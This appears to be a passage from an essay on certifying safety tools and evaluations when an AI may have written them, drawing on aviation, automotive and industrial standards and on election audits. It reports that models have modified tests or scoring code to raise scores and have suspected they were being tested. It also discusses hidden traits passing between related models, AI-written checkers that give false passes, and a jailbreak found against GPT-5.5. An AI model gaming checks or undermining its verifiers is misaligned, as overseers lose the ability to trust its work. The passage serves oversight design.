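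Nobody has shown that this happened to Opus 4.6. In the experiments, researchers deliberately gave the teacher a strong trait and trained the student on little besides the teacher's output. Outsiders can't tell how closely Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 are related, because the public documents don't detail how the training changed. But the similarity that makes Opus 4.5's record informative about Opus 4.6 would also make it easier for a hidden trait to pass between them.

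Reading the training data wouldn't settle the matter. Cloud and colleagues found that AI classifiers couldn't reliably detect the traits in the data, and people who looked through the lists saw only numbers. Like another entry in Roxanne's notebook, a careful inspection that finds nothing wrong wouldn't rule out this fault. A developer would learn more by training a student from the same base model on the transcripts and testing how its behaviour changed.

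## What do certification rules require of the tools they rely on?

Aviation, carmaking and other industries have long had rules for deciding how far to trust a software tool. This process, called tool qualification, is meant to show that a tool doesn't put errors into a product or hide existing ones.

### Aviation's criteria and levels

Developers of aircraft software generally follow the standard DO-178C. It divides software into levels by how much harm a failure could do, from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it wouldn't affect safety. A companion standard, DO-330, covers tools. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts both as one way, though not the only way, to meet US regulations.

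A tool needs qualification if developers use it to replace, reduce or automate a step that DO-178C requires, and nobody verifies its output. According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), compilers usually don't need qualification, because developers test the compiled programs. Those tests would probably miss Thompson's attack, since a tester would have no reason to try "codenih" as a password. DO-178C has a better defence for level A software, because it also requires developers to check any machine code that they can't trace to the source code.

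When a tool does need qualification, the level depends partly on which of three criteria it meets:

- Criterion 1 covers tools whose output becomes part of the aircraft's software, such as a program that turns diagrams into source code. These tools could introduce an error.
- Criterion 2 covers tools that could only miss an error, but whose results developers also use to justify dropping some other step.
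- Criterion 3 covers tools that could only miss an error, where developers claim credit for nothing beyond the check the tool performs.

The criterion and the software level together give a tool qualification level (TQL), from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5:

| Software level | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
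| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A TQL-1 tool has to meet 76 objectives, while a TQL-5 tool has to meet only 14. Most tools are TQL-5, and the Forum for Aeronautical Software describes their qualification as a "full black box approach" that needs no evidence of how the tool was developed. *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013) explains that a company can therefore qualify a commercial tool without any data from its vendor. The company must still write down what it needs the tool to do, review that list for completeness, and test the tool in the environment where it will be used.

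This is reasonable if the danger is accidental error. A checking tool can't damage the aircraft's software, and other checks may catch what it misses. But a suspect AI can get a false pass from a tool that merely misses things, and for most such tools the standard doesn't require any record of where they came from.

### Tools that build other tools

The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Qualification of Tools Used to Develop or Verify a Software Tool* (2017) explains that under DO-330, anyone qualifying a tool at one of the stricter levels, TQL-1 to TQL-4, must also assess the tools used to make it. If one of those tools could introduce an error and nobody verifies its output, it needs the same level as the tool it helped make. If it could only miss an error, it needs TQL-5. The rule then applies to that tool's own tools, and so on, until the developers reach a tool at TQL-5 or one whose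 output somebody verifies.

Qualification can also lapse. Pothon explains that a company can reuse an unchanged tool for the same purpose in the same environment, but must analyse the effect of any change to the tool. A company that used a language model directly as a checker would have to do this analysis for every new version. A script that a model wrote is easier to handle because it stays the same until someone edits it.

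DO-330 also allows a tool's track record to be used as evidence for qualifying it. In Pothon's example, a company qualifies a tool at TQL-5 and notices over time that some of the company's other checks never find any errors. It can then propose dropping those checks and use the record to help qualify the tool at TQL-4. This is better evidence than Roxanne had about her fuel gauge, because the other checks could have found errors. But if the same AI wrote the tool and the other checks, the checks might find nothing because they miss the same errors as the tool, and the company would then be dropping them on the basis of misleading evidence.

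### Cars and industrial plants

The road-vehicle standard, ISO 26262, combines two judgements. Engineers first decide whether a malfunction in the tool could introduce a safety-related error or fail to detect one. If it could, they estimate how likely they are to prevent or notice the malfunction. Analog Devices, a chip maker, and itemis, a software company, describe how this produces a tool confidence level (TCL):

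| Could the tool affect safety? | Confidence in catching its errors | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No | Doesn't matter | TCL 1, no qualification |
| Yes | High | TCL 1, no qualification |
| Yes | Medium | TCL 2, qualification |
| Yes | Low | TCL 3, the strictest qualification |

Under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, a carmaker can qualify a tool by testing it against the requirements for its intended use, evaluating how its developers worked, showing that they followed a safety standard, or relying on a documented history of use. How strongly ISO 26262 recommends each method depends on how dangerous a failure of the vehicle function would be.

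IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, and the standard for chemical plants builds on it. Its 2010 edition sorts tools into three classes. T1 tools, such as text editors, can't affect the finished program. T2 tools help with testing and could miss a fault but not create one. T3 tools, such as compilers, could create a fault in the program. Developers have to assess how much they rely on T2 and T3 tools and how those tools could fail. For T3 tools, they also need evidence that the tool matches its specification.

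### Classifying the plant's script

The AI's analysis script reads the pressure log and isn't part of the controller, so it can't introduce an error into the controller. Suppose the plant treated the controller as the equivalent of level A software and borrowed all three sets of rules:

| Rules | How the plant uses the script | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Only to check the log | Criterion 3, TQL-5 |
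| Aviation | Also to justify skipping a review of the valve code | Criterion 2, TQL-4 |
| ISO 26262 | With a trusted gauge that would expose its errors | TCL 1 |
| ISO 26262 | With no other check on the pressure | TCL 3 |
| IEC 61508 | To support testing | T2 |

At TQL-5, the inspector doesn't have to find out that an AI wrote the script. The tests could still reveal that the script discards readings stuck at 12 bar, if the engineers who wrote the requirements had thought of stuck readings.

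At TQL-4, the AI also counts as a tool because it helped make the script and could have introduced an error into it. Unless somebody verifies the script, the AI needs qualification at TQL-4 too. That would mean describing everything the AI does as a tool and checking that it complies, which is hardly practical for a large language model. Having an engineer verify the script would be much easier, so the rule would sensibly lead the plant to do that, but only if the owner wanted to skip another check.

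The result under ISO 26262 depends on which checks the inspector counts. The owner might argue that the verifier would catch any error in the script, which would put the script at tool confidence level 1 (TCL 1), where it needs no qualification. But the AI also wrote the verifier's front end, and the script and the verifier both work from the half-second average. An inspector who didn't count checks that the AI helped build would put the same script at TCL 3.

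### Independence between people and between tools

Safety standards generally require someone other than the developer to check the most critical work. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes how DO-178C's independence requirements increase with the software level. IEEE 1012, a standard for verifying systems and software, distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence, so a separate team may not be enough if the developer's manager controls that team's budget.

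When a qualified tool checks the output of an unqualified one, supporting material in DO-330 advises developers to avoid a single error that would affect both. Pothon lists separate teams, separate development processes and different technical approaches as ways to do this, and mentions shared software libraries as a problem. An inspector could use this advice to object to one AI writing both tools.

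None of these rules has a category for a tool written by the system under test. They were written with people and companies in mind, and for tools that fail by accident. DO-178C may still help, because it also requires developers to be able to trace every piece of code to a requirement, and an inspector can object to any code that has none, even if it works. This would catch an unexplained password, but it would not catch a rule that discards stuck readings if the script was required to remove faulty ones.

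In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) adapt the older ideas to AI agents that write software. They propose that the verifying agent shouldn't see the builder's conversation or tests, and that the builder's software shouldn't be able to start, configure or stop the verifier. The verifier's objective shouldn't depend on the builder's success. The verifier should write its first tests from the specification before it sees the code. It should report faults but not repair them, because an agent that repairs the program becomes a second builder. Under their proposal, people approve beforehand what the verifier must demonstrate and decide at the end whether to release the program.

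They tested parts of this on three small services with 46 deliberately planted faults. A verifier that started with a fresh context found more of the faults than the builder's own tests did, though its expected answer for a correct program was occasionally wrong. Using a model from another company didn't increase the number of faults found, which fits the evidence that leading models tend to make the same mistakes. However, they measured how well tests catch planted faults, so the results don't show that a fresh context would protect against a model biased toward passing its successor or its own program.

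### What regulators said in 2025 and 2026

The FAA's *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services* (2025) set an interim policy for the agency's own employees and contractors, due to be cancelled in March 2026. The aviation news outlet AIN (2025) reported that staff must not cite generative AI as direct evidence or authority for a decision. An FAA engineer therefore couldn't base an approval on a chatbot's answer, but the notice didn't cover manufacturers that used test tools made by an AI.

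EASA, Europe's aviation regulator, addressed tools more directly in a paper for a September 2026 conference. EASA (2026) wrote that AI-based tools may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output. It said a company that relies on the output in safety-related work without such verification should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. This extends DO-330's basic rule to AI, but the paper doesn't define "independently", so it is unclear whether verification by a second model from the same family would count.

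Engineers doubt that the present standards are adequate for AI tools. Charrier (2026), of the software company Wind River, pointed out in *AI-Based Tooling* that qualification assumes predictable tools, whereas AI gives approximate answers. Speaking at a June 2026 workshop held by ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, Charrier concluded that a human must stay in the loop until someone updates the standard. EASA warns that putting a human in the loop isn't enough, and that the person's role has to be clear and workable.

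Charrier's objection applies to a model that does the checking itself. The plant's script always gives the same answer, so it would satisfy a demand for predictability even though an AI wrote it. New standards could miss this case if they cover only tools that contain AI. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026) lists two standards that were in preparation: ISO 22440, whose draft has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, and the aviation standard ED-324, which was due by the end of 2026.

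### Elections that don't depend on the voting machine

Election officials can instead check the result without trusting the machine that produced it. In 2006 the cryptographer Ronald Rivest and John Wack of the US standards agency NIST called a voting system "software-independent" if an undetected change or error in its software can't cause an undetectable change or error in the outcome. The software may still be faulty or corrupt, as long as people can discover that it has changed the result.

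A touchscreen machine that stores votes only in its memory fails this test, because a recount would read the same memory. A scanner that counts paper ballots can pass, because people can count the paper by hand. Rivest and Wack called a system strongly software-independent if officials can also correct the result without holding the election again, which paper usually allows.

Counting every ballot by hand is slow, so some officials use a risk-limiting audit. They examine randomly chosen ballots until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won or have counted every ballot. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will approve a wrong winner.

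Suppose a machine reports that Ann beat Bob by 55% to 45%, and officials choose a risk limit of 5%. Under a method that Mark Lindeman, Philip Stark and Vincent Yates published in 2012, the officials start with a score of 1. They multiply it by 0.55/0.5, or 1.1, for each ballot for Ann and by 0.45/0.5, or 0.9, for each ballot for Bob. They stop when the score reaches 1/0.05, or 20.

If the candidates had really tied, the average multiplier would be 0.5 × 1.1 + 0.5 × 0.9, or 1. If Bob had won, it would be lower. A score that starts at 1 and doesn't rise on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, so the risk is at most 5%.

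If the reported result is right, the average number of ballots needed is roughly

2 × ln(1/α) / *m*²

where α is the risk limit and *m* is the margin as a fraction. Here that gives 2 × 3.00 / 0.01, or about 600. A more exact formula gives 608, and an unlucky audit can take twice as many. The number hardly depends on how many people voted, but it rises steeply in close elections. A margin of 2 points needs about 15,000 ballots.

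The audit depends on securely stored paper ballots that show what voters wanted. If a machine prints the ballots and voters don't read them, a corrupt machine can print the wrong name and the audit will confirm its result. The choice of ballots to check must also be unpredictable, so officials in Colorado roll ten-sided dice in public.

### What would be the paper record for an AI system?

By analogy, a safety certificate would be software-independent if no undetected fault in the AI's tools could cause an undetectable false pass. The plant's certificate is not software-independent, because once the sensor has averaged the pressure, nobody can recover the spike from the log. An old pen-and-paper chart recorder with its own connection to the reactor could record the spike if the pen moved quickly enough.

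To find a dangerous spike in that record, an inspector should look at the highest point on the chart rather than sample at random. Random sampling works in an election because a machine has to change many ballots to overturn a 10-point margin, so a sample is likely to expose it. But a single dangerous spike might last a fifth of a second in a year. If the inspector checked 600 of the year's 63 million half-second periods at random, the chance of hitting that spike would be about 1 in 105,000.

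Sampling suits AI evaluations better, because they often measure how frequently a model misbehaves. The closest equivalent to a ballot is a complete transcript of what the model did, saved by software the model did not help write. If an AI grader has approved a model, people could read a random sample of the transcripts without seeing the grader's scores. As with the plant's blind challenges, reading about 60 transcripts would give them a 95% chance of finding misbehaviour that occurs in one transcript in 20, if they recognise it. For misbehaviour that occurs in one transcript in 10,000, they would need to read about 30,000 to have the same chance.

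The comparison with ballots has a more basic weakness. A full count settles who won because ballots are the votes themselves, whereas a transcript records only what the model did on one occasion. If the model recognised the test, even a perfect reading of every transcript might not show how it would act elsewhere. An inspector can keep an independent record of a model's actions, but no such record exists for its goals.

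### Outside evaluators and their tools

AI developers increasingly let other organisations test their models. This at least partly addresses managerial and financial independence, though a developer may keep some control, as Anthropic did with its veto over METR's review. It does not ensure technical independence, because an outside evaluator may still use the developer's tools.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators state exactly what claim they are testing and describe the harness, the budget and the checks they made for misleading results. The harness can change the outcome considerably. For example, GPT-5.5 did better on long cybersecurity tasks when its harness condensed earlier work in a way that kept the important details. A test with a poor harness could therefore make a model look less dangerous than it is.

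The playbook also shows why people need to read the transcripts. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after reviewers excluded successes in which the model had exploited a shortcut. Apollo Research found little sign in GPT-5.5's answers that it was deliberately underperforming, but in 52% of the relevant samples the model's reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected it was being tested for alignment.

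NIST warned in late 2025 that agents which can run code have many ways to cheat on evaluations. It cited cases METR had seen of models modifying the tests or scoring code to raise their scores. NIST counts any solution that violates the evaluator's intent as cheating, whether or not the model understood that it was. This definition is also useful for tools, because an inspector can show that a script hides spikes without proving that the AI meant it to.

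In its playbook, OpenAI asks outside evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least one baseline with Codex, its own coding agent. This is sensible because customers are likely to use the same software, and evaluators can still try stronger harnesses. But OpenAI's models have helped build the software that runs them for customers, so evaluators who follow this advice are probably using a harness that the tested model or a closely related one helped write. The playbook's list of what a report should contain doesn't include who or what wrote the harness and the grader.

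In at least one documented case, an evaluator used the developer's AI to build a tool. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, it used OpenAI's Codex to create a custom harness to attack them. OpenAI doesn't specify which model Codex was running. The institute found a universal jailbreak, a single method that got GPT-5.5 to answer all the malicious cybersecurity requests OpenAI had supplied.

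The institute's jailbreak finding is credible even though an OpenAI model helped write the harness, because anyone with the transcripts can see that the tested model gave forbidden answers. A model trying to protect itself or a related model would have written a harness that failed. If the institute had found no jailbreak, it would have needed to repeat the attack with a harness that no OpenAI model had helped write.
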